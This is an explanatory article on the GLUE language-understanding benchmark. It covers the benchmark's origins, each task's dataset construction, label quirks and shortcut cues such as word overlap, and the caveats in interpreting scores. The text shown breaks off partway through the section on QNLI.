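# The GLUE benchmark: what its tasks measure and how to run it and read its scores

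## What GLUE is and why it was built

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a benchmark for language models. It has nine English tasks, each using single sentences or pairs of sentences, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the nine results. Wang, Singh and colleagues, at New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind, introduced it in *GLUE* (2018). Most systems at the time handled only one task and did badly on text unlike their training data, and the team wanted a test that would favour models with a broader command of English. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that the best models had already passed the level of non-expert humans on GLUE, and proposed a harder set of tasks. Researchers still publish GLUE results, mostly in papers on small language models and on cheaper or more private ways of training language models.

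### How a model learns a GLUE task

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a fixed scoring method, so that different people can compare their models. In GLUE, each question is a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the answer is usually a label such as "positive" or "same meaning". Each task divides its examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developer tests the model on the development set to choose settings, such as how many times to go through the training data. The final score comes from the test set, whose examples were not used for training or for choosing settings.

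The third set, the test set, is needed because choosing settings by their development scores is a weak form of learning from the development set. If someone tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best development score, that score is probably partly due to luck and will tend to be a little too high. Anyone can download GLUE's training and development labels, but the organisers keep the test labels private.

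In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google set the two-stage training pattern that most models in current GLUE tables follow. The first stage, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of those, and adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it got better at predicting the originals. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained model further on the labelled examples of one task. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights and represents a text as 768 numbers, so a task with two possible labels adds an output layer of only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, old and new, and takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues went through each task's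 training set three times and reported that any result in the paper could be reproduced from the pretrained model in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines.

BERT is an encoder model. It processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word depends on the words on both sides, and it outputs numbers that a classifier turns into a label. For a sentence pair, the developer joins the two sentences into one input with a separator between them, and the model can compare any word in one with any word in the other. OpenAI's first GPT model, from the same year, processed text strictly from left to right. Both kinds of model can be tested on GLUE, but encoders are well suited to it because its tasks require a label rather than new text.

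### What stood before GLUE

Before BERT, many researchers wanted to build a universal sentence encoder, a program that would turn any sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) useful for any later task. Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, built a toolkit that compares these encoders using standard processing and settings. Until then, each research group had used its own, on datasets small enough for those details to change the results. SentEval keeps the encoder frozen, trains a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors, and uses the classifier's performance as a measure of their quality. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier receives *u*, *v*, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product.

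Wang and colleagues objected to that last step. By the time the classifier compares the two sentences, the system has reduced each to one vector and can no longer match words in one against words in the other. They pointed to SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs. As of April 2018, the best one-vector model had scored 86.3% on it, and the best model with attention, the technique that does this matching, had scored 89.3%. They also disliked the choice of tasks. Many of SentEval's tasks were close relatives of sentiment analysis, and models had nearly solved a few others, so scores on those were not very informative.

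A second, much more ambitious benchmark appeared in June 2018, about two months after the first version of the GLUE paper. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recast ten tasks as question answering, including translation, summarisation and writing database queries. The model receives a text and a question, such as a request for the German translation, and must produce the answer in words. One model takes all ten tasks, and its scores, each out of 100, add up to a "decaScore" out of 1,000. Sharing one model helped some tasks and hurt others. McCann and colleagues trained a network on all the tasks together, after a first phase on question answering alone. It scored 34.7 on extracting kinds of facts it had not met in training, compared with 15.6 for a network trained only on that task. On translation it scored 13.7, compared with 25.5 for the single-task network.

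GLUE requires less of a model than that, and it accepts more kinds of models than SentEval does. A model only has to take in one or two sentences and return a prediction, and its developer can choose how it does this. The team called the benchmark model-agnostic in this sense.

GLUE encourages general models by mixing large and small datasets. Some of the nine tasks have hundreds of thousands of training examples, and the team deliberately included others with a few thousand or fewer. A model trained from scratch will learn little from 635 examples, so a developer who wants a good average score has to draw on the larger tasks or on unlabelled text. Wang and colleagues expected competitive systems to share most of their weights across tasks, but they did not require it, and an entry may use nine separate models.

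Developers who follow the BERT recipe fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task, a practice that the rule allowed but the team had only half expected. The copies share only their pretrained starting point, so their GLUE score shows how well that starting point adapts to each task, but does not show that any single trained model can do all of them.

### The nine tasks

Four of the tasks are forms of entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI). The model must decide whether someone reading one sentence, the premise, would conclude that a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true. The other five tasks concern grammar, sentiment and similarity in meaning. The counts below come from the copy of GLUE distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models.

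| Task | What the model has to decide | Training | Development | Test | Metric | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this string of words a possible English sentence? | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | Books and articles on linguistics |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | Accuracy | Film reviews |
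| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 | Online news |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 | The question site Quora |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How close in meaning are these two sentences, on a numerical scale? | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | Headlines, captions, NLI data |
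| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 9,815 + 9,832 | 9,796 + 9,847 | Accuracy | Speech, fiction, government reports and others |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Accuracy | Wikipedia |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, yes or no? | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | Accuracy | News and Wikipedia |
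| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does the sentence still hold with its pronoun replaced by this noun? | 635 | 71 | 146 | Accuracy | Fiction books |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives for tasks where one label is much more common than the other, and the two correlations for STS-B measure how closely the model's ratings follow those of human judges. MNLI has two development sets and two test sets because half of its evaluation examples come from kinds of text absent from the training data.

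Some training set sizes in the original paper differ from those in the released files. The paper lists 7,000 training examples for STS-B and 706 for WNLI, but the files contain 5,749 and 635. The paper's figures match the training and development sets combined.

The team built these tasks from existing datasets and reshaped a few, turning a question-answering dataset into QNLI, for example, and a set of pronoun puzzles into WNLI. GLUE added the common format, the single score and the server. To enter, a developer runs a system on the unlabelled test examples of all nine tasks and uploads the predictions. The website marks them against the hidden labels and returns a score for each task and the average. It also reports results on a separate diagnostic set, which the team wrote by hand to show what kinds of sentence a model gets wrong. These results do not count towards the average.

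The server accepts two submissions a day from each user. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a developer with unlimited submissions could tune a system to the test set. The labels are better hidden for some tasks than for others. For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, Wang and colleagues used private test data, with labels they obtained directly from the datasets' creators. The other five tasks use material that was already public, so someone determined to cheat could have looked up many of the answers.

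### The first scores

The team built GLUE's launch baselines, now only of historical interest, around a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, with a small classifier for each task. They trained one shared network on all nine tasks in the multi-task version and a separate network for each task in the single-task version. They also tried adding attention between the two sentences of a pair, and replacing ordinary word vectors with ELMo, word representations from a pretrained language model.

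The best multi-task model, which used both attention and ELMo, scored 70.0 on the test sets, while the best single-task setup scored 66.5. The team had hoped for this result, since it suggested that tasks could benefit from one another's data, but it was not very robust. In the first version of the paper, separate networks had scored higher, at 60.3 compared with 56.7 for the best shared BiLSTM, and the team changed its training procedure between the two versions.

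The later development scores also put the separate networks ahead, by 68.7 to 67.3, but only because of WNLI, the smallest task. Its development set has 71 examples, of which the leading single-task setup got 40 right and the leading shared model got 16. The shared model did far worse than chance because of a quirk in how the dataset divides its examples. Without WNLI, the shared model leads by 72.9 to 70.2, so a difference of 24 answers reversed a comparison based on tens of thousands of development examples.

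WNLI did not cause this problem on the test set, but its scores there were uninformative. Of its 146 test examples, 95 are labeled "not entailment", so a program that always gives this answer scores 65.1%, and no baseline did better. Devlin and colleagues called the task problematic and left it out of their average. Many GLUE tables omit it for the same reason and have eight columns instead of nine.

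In the baselines with a separate network for each task, replacing ordinary word vectors with ELMo raised the CoLA development score from 17.6 to 44.1 (a Matthews correlation multiplied by 100). Scores on several other tasks fell, however, and the average of all nine rose only from 66.7 to 68.7. Pretraining the whole network, as BERT did a few months later, had a much larger effect than pretraining only the word representations.

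### Two uses of a GLUE score

One of the two main uses of GLUE today is ranking pretrained models. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) compares small encoders by their average over eight GLUE development sets and reports 86.0 for its own EdgeCoder-31M, 83.5 for a competitor of about the same size, and 88.4 for ModernBERT-base (149 million weights). Such scores depend heavily on how they were obtained. Here, each score is the best from a sweep of settings, the competitors' figures come from other papers, and EdgeCoder-31M was first trained on MNLI for three of the smaller tasks.

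The other purpose is to test a method of fine-tuning. Researchers keep the pretrained model the same and change how they train it, for example by updating only a small fraction of the weights to save memory, or by adding noise during training to protect the people whose records are in the data. They then compare the result with full fine-tuning, usually hoping that the scores will hardly differ. Luck in a small test set or a single training run can create a false difference in a ranking, and in these comparisons it can also hide a real one. If a task is too small to reveal a loss of one or two points, a method that loses that much accuracy may well appear to match full fine-tuning.

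## The sentiment, acceptability and paraphrase tasks

How much a lost point on a task matters depends partly on what the task's labels measure. The usual one-line descriptions of the five tasks on sentiment, grammar and similarity in meaning omit much about how the makers of each dataset chose the text and what they asked raters to judge.

### SST-2: is this positive or negative?

The text of SST-2 comes from critics' film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. An older dataset contained 10,662 excerpts from these reviews, each labelled positive or negative based on the critic's view of the whole film. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, replaced those labels with finer ones. They ran the excerpts through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases, and got 11,855 sentences and 215,154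 distinct phrases. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then rated every phrase, three workers to a phrase, on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. They saw phrases picked at random, so that the surrounding text would not affect their ratings. An SST-2 label therefore records how readers rated the words without context, which may differ from the critic's opinion of the film.

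The two-way version drops the neutral sentences, about 20% of the total. That leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. "The action is stilted" is labeled negative and "it's Robert Duvall!" positive. Because this version has no neutral sentences, a high score does not show that a model can tell an opinion from a plot summary.

GLUE's development and test sets match those counts exactly, but its training file has 67,349 items, nearly ten times the 6,920 sentences, and most of them are phrases. Even if the file contains all 6,920 sentences, the other 60,429 items, or 90% of the file, must be something else. Only 13 of the first 100 rows end in a full stop or exclamation mark, and a few of those are fragments too, such as "is pretty damned funny". In rows 400 to 499, taken from another copy on Hugging Face, 20 end that way. Typical items are "of saucy" and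 "heroes", both labelled positive, and "the horrors", labelled negative. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' statement that they used only sentence-level labels, and with the description on Hugging Face, which calls each item a complete sentence.

A model learns SST-2 mostly from fragments, but the test consists of whole sentences. Some fragments have the opposite label to the sentence they come from. "As a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist" is negative in the training file, but the full sentence recommends a film for Karen Black's performance in that role and is labeled positive. A sample of 1,000 training items drawn to imitate a small dataset will be mostly phrases of a few words. Because one sentence can supply many overlapping items, a privacy method that limits the influence of each item gives weaker protection to a whole sentence. Older results from models trained on the 6,920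 sentences alone are hard to compare with GLUE results, because those models had far fewer labels to learn from. Hugging Face hosts another version of the two-way data and warns against comparing results on it with results on GLUE's SST-2.

SST-2 mostly tests whether a model knows which words are favourable. In Socher and colleagues' experiments, a model that averaged word vectors and ignored word order classified 80.1% of the test sentences correctly. A simple statistical classifier that used single words and adjacent word pairs got 83.1%, and the team's own network, which followed the phrase structure, got 85.4%. The gap was much wider where structure decides the answer. When the team negated 21 positive sentences, the word-pair classifier registered the change in 19.0% of cases and the network in 71.4%.

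Sentences of the form "X but Y", with a different sentiment in each half, have little effect on the total score. They make up 131 of the 2,210 sentences in the original test set, or 6%, so a fine-tuning method that newly failed on a third of them would lose only about two points.

### CoLA: is this a possible sentence?

Linguists wrote CoLA's sentences, usually as evidence in an argument about grammar. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected the 10,657 sentences from 23 textbooks, articles and other works, and kept the judgment printed with each sentence wherever they could. For example, "They can sing" is acceptable and "many evidence was provided" is not. The linguists who wrote those works based the judgments on their own intuitions or those of other native speakers, without common instructions.

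"Acceptable" here means that a native speaker would feel the string to be a possible sentence of English. A string can fail because of a wrong word form ("Maryann should leaving"), a broken structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or a clash of meaning between a verb and the words around it ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). The team removed several other kinds of bad example that linguists discuss:

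- sentences that only break a rule taught at school, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with"
- sentences that are odd because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour"
- sentences that are fine in themselves but cannot have a particular meaning, such as "He loves John" for a John who loves himself
- sentences with impossible words, such as "arrivable"

A high CoLA score is therefore not evidence that a model can judge style or plausibility. The sentences also don't resemble the mistakes people make in ordinary writing. More than 40% of the development sentences involve unusual arrangements of a verb's subject and objects, such as passives, partly because several of the sources are about these arrangements.

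The team also edited the examples, replacing rare words ("unscrews" became "detaches" in one sentence) and splitting examples with optional parts into separate items. One such example became "Betsy buttered the toast", which is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast", which is not. Many unacceptable sentences in CoLA are this close to an acceptable one, so learning which words are typical of each label helps a model little. This is probably one reason GLUE's launch baselines did so badly on CoLA until they used a pretrained language model.

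Seventeen of CoLA's sources form the in-domain part, which supplies the whole training set, 527 development sentences and 530 test sentences. The other six form the out-of-domain part, which supplies 516 development and 533 test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues split the corpus this way to see whether a model had merely adapted to the sources and topics it was trained on. GLUE merges the two parts and reports one number, so readers cannot tell from a CoLA score whether a model lost points on familiar sources or on new ones.

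CoLA's out-of-domain sentences are not necessarily harder, since the largest of their six unseen sources, with 460 of the 1,049 sentences, is itself a syntax textbook. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) divides its Japanese sentences more sharply, with those from textbooks and handbooks in one part and those from journal articles in the other. The language models tested in that paper did well on local relations, such as those between a verb and its objects, and worse when the related words were far apart. Warstadt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the much weaker networks of 2018.

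About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a program that labels every sentence acceptable has an accuracy of about 70% but a Matthews correlation of zero. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority judgment contradicted 13% of the labels. The dataset's creators attributed one or two percentage points of this disagreement to errors in reading the scanned sources, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect.

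### MRPC: do these news sentences mean the same?

Journalists wrote the sentences in MRPC, and software paired them. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, began with about 13 million sentence pairs from clusters of news articles. They kept pairs from articles with an identifiable author in which:

- each sentence had 5 to 40 words
- the two sentences shared at least three words
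- the shorter sentence was at least two-thirds as long as the longer
- the vocabulary of the two differed by at least eight insertions or deletions, to exclude trivial rewrites

This left 49,375 pairs. A classifier trained on other, hand-labelled pairs then picked out 20,574 likely paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett set it to accept doubtful pairs, because they also wanted near misses, and drew the final 5,801 pairs at random from the 20,574.

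Two raters were told to decide whether the sentences in each pair, at a high level, "mean the same thing", and a third settled disagreements. They said yes to 67% of the pairs (GLUE reports 68%), so the majority label in MRPC is "equivalent". In one equivalent pair, both sentences report that Charles O. Prince, 53, will succeed a Mr. Weill, but only one adds that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. The raters rejected a pair about the death of a Mrs. Slough, in which one sentence gives her date of birth and age and the other calls her the oldest living American at the time.

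Dolan and Brockett kept the standard loose on purpose. They explained that if each sentence had to imply everything in the other, almost the only pairs left would be near copies. Each time they tried to make the task more precise, for example by letting raters mark that one sentence fully implied the other, agreement got worse. In the end, the raters largely decided for themselves how much extra information to tolerate, and they agreed on 84% of pairs.

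Dolan and Brockett also replaced several kinds of detail, including days and sums of money, with general tags before the raters saw the sentences, then restored the original words before releasing the data. Raters could therefore have labeled two sentences with different sums "equivalent", and a model that labels them "not equivalent" because of that difference would be marked wrong.

MRPC thus rewards models for recognising that two sentences report the same news, but it is a poor test of exact equivalence. Its makers expected it to be useful mainly for evaluation. They thought it might be unsuitable for training because it was small and because of how they had selected the pairs. GLUE still uses most of the pairs for training.

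### QQP: do these questions ask the same thing?

Quora users wrote the questions in QQP. The announcement reposted in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release* explains that the company wants one page for each distinct question. Quora published the data to encourage work on detecting duplicates. The software company Explosion describes the label as whether two questions ask for the same information. This is a practical standard, since the same answers can serve two questions well even if their meanings differ.

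Joshua New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question about which of the two to choose as an example of a duplicate pair. In a non-duplicate pair on Hugging Face, one question is about the life of a maths student and the other is about preparing for a Japanese language exam. A model can reject that pair from the topic alone. Most non-duplicates are more similar than this, because Quora took them mainly from questions it considered related.

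Less is known about the quality of the Quora Question Pairs (QQP) labels than about those of MRPC or CoLA. In *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) examined their models' errors and found some subjectivity in the labelling. Their best model was the simplest kind of neural network they tried, one that treats a question as an unordered collection of words. It beat recurrent networks, which read words in order, and networks with attention.

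In the QQP training data, 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates, whereas most pairs in MRPC are paraphrases. Wang and colleagues noticed that the QQP test set has a different label distribution from the training set, and this alone can change a score. A model that correctly classifies 90% of duplicates and 90% of non-duplicates has an accuracy of 90% whatever the balance, but its F1 score is about 87 if 37% of the pairs are duplicates and about 78 if only 20% are. A gap between development and test F1 on QQP therefore doesn't by itself indicate overfitting.

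### Word overlap as a cue

A model can do well on both paraphrase datasets by checking how many words the two sentences share. In MRPC, non-paraphrases have fewer words in common than paraphrases, according to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022). *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found only about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. This data therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn that "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are different questions.

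The team at Google built a dataset of such pairs, called PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). A program marked each word as a noun, an adjective, a place name and so on, and swapped words of the same kind. It kept the new sentence if a language model rated it nearly as probable as the original. Reviewers corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged each pair. The team used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. For pairs from Wikipedia, they added paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. The part based on QQP has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

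The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The last column shows the effect of adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the QQP training set.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (single words and adjacent pairs) | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM, one vector per question | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
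| Attention between words, without word order | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

BERT called nearly every pair a paraphrase, so its 33.5% is close to what a program would score by always giving that answer. Other papers also report lower scores on PAWS than on QQP. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 91.3% for BERT on QQP and 32.2% on PAWS. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested two general-purpose measures of sentence similarity on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The measure that did better on QQP scored a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase 83% of the time on that dataset and 61% of the time on PAWS. Chance is 50% on both.

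The low scores came more from the training data than from any limit in BERT. Training on about 12,000 extra examples raised its PAWS accuracy to 85.0%, while its QQP accuracy stayed at 90.5%. The word-count model learned almost nothing from the same examples. BERT leads that model by only 7 points on QQP, although it is far better at using word order. A fine-tuning method that damaged this ability might therefore barely lower the QQP score.

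The pairs in PAWS are artificial, and real Quora questions seldom differ only in word order, so a model that fails on PAWS may still be good at finding duplicates on the site. *ParaFusion* (2024), a later paper on paraphrase data, calls a considerable part of PAWS noisy but rates the labelled part highly. The scores in the table come from pairs that people had checked, though the raters sometimes had trouble judging them. They split three to two over whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means the same as asking it with the centuries swapped.

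MRPC also lacks paraphrases with hardly any words in common. It excludes pairs with fewer than three shared words, which Dolan and Brockett thought were in many ways the most interesting. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) set out to collect paraphrases with as little overlap as possible. A model that relies on shared words will tend to miss these, just as it wrongly accepts the pairs in PAWS.

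### STS-B: how similar are these sentences?

STS-B replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, assembled it from six years of an annual competition on measuring sentence similarity. The raters' guide defines each whole number with an example:

| Score | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
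| 4 | Differ only in unimportant details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly the same, but something important differs | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
| 2 | Different meanings, some shared details | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
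| 1 | Same topic only | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

The scale therefore runs from 0 to 5. Wang and colleagues gave it as 1 to 5, and the Hugging Face description includes both ranges. The copy distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, correctly gives 0 to 5. The mistake does not change a score directly, because a correlation stays the same when all of a model's outputs are shifted or scaled by the same amount. But it can do harm if a developer raises every prediction below 1 to 1, which would erase the difference between sentence pairs on the same topic and pairs with nothing in common.

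Most labels are not whole numbers. For the pairs added in 2017, each label is the average of five crowdworkers' ratings. Workers needed no training in linguistics to follow the guide, and they could use their knowledge of the world.

Half of the 8,628 sentence pairs in STS-B come from news, and 38% come from image and video captions. The remaining 1,079 come from online forums, which the GLUE paper does not mention. The paper lists natural language inference data as a source, but only 250 pairs use sentences from that data, all in the development and test sets. Cer and colleagues re-paired those sentences so that the original entailment labels would not reveal how similar the sentences in a pair were.

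The training, development and test sets of STS-B differ in their mix of sources. Forum text makes up 8% of the training set, 25% of the development set and 18% of the test set, and each set takes it from a different collection. The best system in the team's comparison had a correlation (multiplied by 100) of 84.7 on the development set and 81.0 on the test set, while a simple average of word vectors fell from 70.0 to 56.5. The difference in sources may or may not be the cause of these drops. Either way, a development score on STS-B should not be compared with another system's test score.

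STS-B tests how well a model judges how much meaning two sentences share, but a single similarity score does not show how the sentences differ. The pair about birds flying out of the nest and into it scores 2, as do many pairs that do not conflict. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017) notes that a similarity score does not account for negation, and so treats similarity and entailment as complementary tasks.

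Word overlap caused errors here too. In one pair, a man carries a canoe with a dog in one sentence, and a dog carries a man in a canoe in the other. People gave the pair an average of 1.8, but four of five leading systems in the 2017 competition gave it between 4.6 and 5.0. Another pair from the competition described a girl in the water, with goggles and a swimming cap in one sentence and without them in the other. People gave it 3.0, while four systems gave it at least 4.0 and the fifth gave it 0.1.

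## The entailment tasks and the diagnostic set

Entailment, unlike similarity in meaning, can hold in only one direction. "Ann bought a red car" entails "Ann bought a car", but the reverse is not true because the second sentence doesn't specify the colour. Four GLUE tasks and the separate diagnostic set test whether a model can recognise entailment. They all use the label "entailment", but their standards for applying it differ.

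### Entailment as readers judge it

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, which supplied the data for GLUE's RTE task, used a looser standard. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (PASCAL, 2005) defines entailment by what people would typically infer from a text, given an ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge. Under NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*, a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...".

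In one pair from the first challenge, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The hypothesis does not strictly follow, because he could have been wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994. The annotators still labelled it true because the inference is very probable. To limit disputes, the organisers told them to avoid pairs whose inference was possible but not clearly very likely.

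Entailment can also depend on background knowledge. A reader may infer from "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" that Peugeot manufactures cars. The organisers also ignored tense, because the text and hypothesis might come from documents written at different times. A sentence about what the Cavern Club paid the Beatles for lunchtime sessions therefore entails that the Beatles "perform" there at lunchtime.

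Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divides the true pairs into "entailed" ones, where the hypothesis is true in every reasonable world where the text is true, and "implied" ones. Hypotheses that repeat part of a quotation are usually "implied", since the person quoted could have said something false. A program that applied strict logic would therefore get some RTE items wrong. The looser standard suits the organisers' intended uses, such as question answering, where a passage has to support an answer well enough for a reader to accept it.

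### RTE: does the text support the statement?

For the first challenge, PASCAL's annotators collected pairs in seven settings, each modelled on an application. In the question-answering setting, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", found a passage with a candidate answer, and turned the question and answer into a statement such as "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". In the machine-translation setting, they compared an automatic translation with a human one. Half of the pairs were true and half were false. The annotators tried to keep word overlap from predicting the label, and produced more false pairs than true pairs at very high overlap.

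A pair counts as entailment only if the text supports the hypothesis, even when the hypothesis is true. In an RTE pair reprinted in *SuperGLUE*, the text reports the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Reeve was paralysed in a riding accident, but the text doesn't mention it, so the pair is labelled false. A pretrained model that relies on remembered facts instead of the text will get items like this wrong.

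GLUE combines data from the first, second, third and fifth challenges. Wang and colleagues left out the fourth because its data were not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because they did not fit the standard format. According to a Stanford University course handout (2020), the first three challenges used two labels and the fourth used three (entailment, contradiction and unknown). For data with three labels, the GLUE team merged contradiction and neutral (their name for "unknown") into "not entailment".

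So an RTE score cannot show whether a model tells a conflict from missing information. The Reeve pair has the same label as a pair whose text says American Airlines has begun laying off flight attendants and whose hypothesis says it will recall them.

PASCAL's organisers also warned against using the results to predict performance in an application, because they had deliberately favoured non-trivial pairs and balanced the two labels. Real uses would have a different mix.

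### MNLI: entailment, contradiction or neither?

For MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten sources of American English and hired 387 crowdworkers to write the hypotheses (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples, so the three labels were equally common in the raw data.

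"Definitely correct" is stricter than "most likely true". A careful MNLI worker might well have put the cardinal's death in 1993 under "might be correct". The two tasks therefore draw the line between entailment and neutral differently, at least in their written instructions.

The table shows three examples from the development set, with the votes of the workers who checked them.

| Premise and source | Hypothesis | Official label | Votes |
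|---|---|---|---|
| "Met my first girlfriend that way." (conversation) | "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." | Contradiction | 3 contradiction, 1 neutral |
| "I am a lacto-vegetarian." (*Slate* magazine) | "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." | Neutral | 3 neutral, 1 entailment |
| "... the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" (report of the 9/11 commission) | "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." | Entailment | 4 entailment |

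In the training set, each pair's label is the one its writer was instructed to match. For the development and test sets, four more workers labeled each pair, and the majority of the five labels became the official one. All five agreed on 58.2% of pairs. The majority label matched the writer's for 92.6% of pairs and differed from it for 5.6%, and in the remaining 1.8% no label got three votes. If the training pairs are of similar quality, about 7% of their labels would fail the same check.

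Williams and colleagues advised leaving pairs with no majority label out of standard evaluations. GLUE's organisers appear to have followed this advice, since their development set has 19,647 pairs, 1.8% fewer than the original's 20,000.

Some disagreement between annotators arises because the definition of contradiction doesn't settle whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Otherwise the pair is neutral. The older SNLI dataset limited this problem by using only image captions, where both sentences describe one concrete scene. Williams and colleagues expected more trouble with abstract text such as government documents. After adjusting the instructions in pilot rounds, they were surprised that agreement was nearly the same as in SNLI.

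The training data cover only five of the ten sources. The matched test set uses those five: fiction, government documents, *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The mismatched set uses the others:

- the report of the 9/11 commission
- face-to-face conversations
- fundraising letters
- non-fiction books from Oxford University Press
- short articles on linguistics from the magazine *Verbatim*

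The mismatched set was meant to test transfer to unfamiliar text, but it was no harder for early models. In the GLUE paper, 16 of the 17 systems had scores on the two sets within 0.7 points of each other. The strongest network in the MNLI paper had 72.3% accuracy on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. Its accuracy differed more between individual sources, with 74.8% on government documents and 67.9% on *Slate*, both of which are in the matched set. Williams and colleagues expected a gap between the two sets to appear once models could fit the training sources more closely.

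The matched and mismatched sets differ only in the source of their premises. Workers from the same group wrote the hypotheses for both, with similar instructions, and left some of the same cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. A good mismatched score is therefore evidence that a model can handle new kinds of text, but not that it can handle entailment examples made in a different way.

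MNLI is also useful as training data for smaller tasks. In *SuperGLUE*, which kept RTE unchanged, the large version of BERT scored 71.6% on RTE after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.0% when it was trained on MNLI first. RTE scores with and without this extra step are not comparable. Wang and colleagues recommend SNLI's 550,000 pairs as extra training data, but Williams and colleagues found that adding SNLI to the training data made no significant difference to MNLI scores.

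### QNLI: does this sentence contain the answer?

QNLI comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The original task is to find the exact answer in the paragraph. Wang and colleagues turned it into a decision about a single sentence.

Take an invented paragraph with three sentences: "The harbour lighthouse is the tallest lighthouse on the coast. It began operating in 1871. Two keepers lived there until 1960." The question is "When did the harbour lighthouse open?" The conversion goes as follows:

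1. Pair the question with each sentence, which gives three pairs.
2. Represent the question and each sentence by the average of their word vectors, and compare them. Here the first sentence would probably come out as the most similar, because it repeats "harbour lighthouse", although the answer is in the second.
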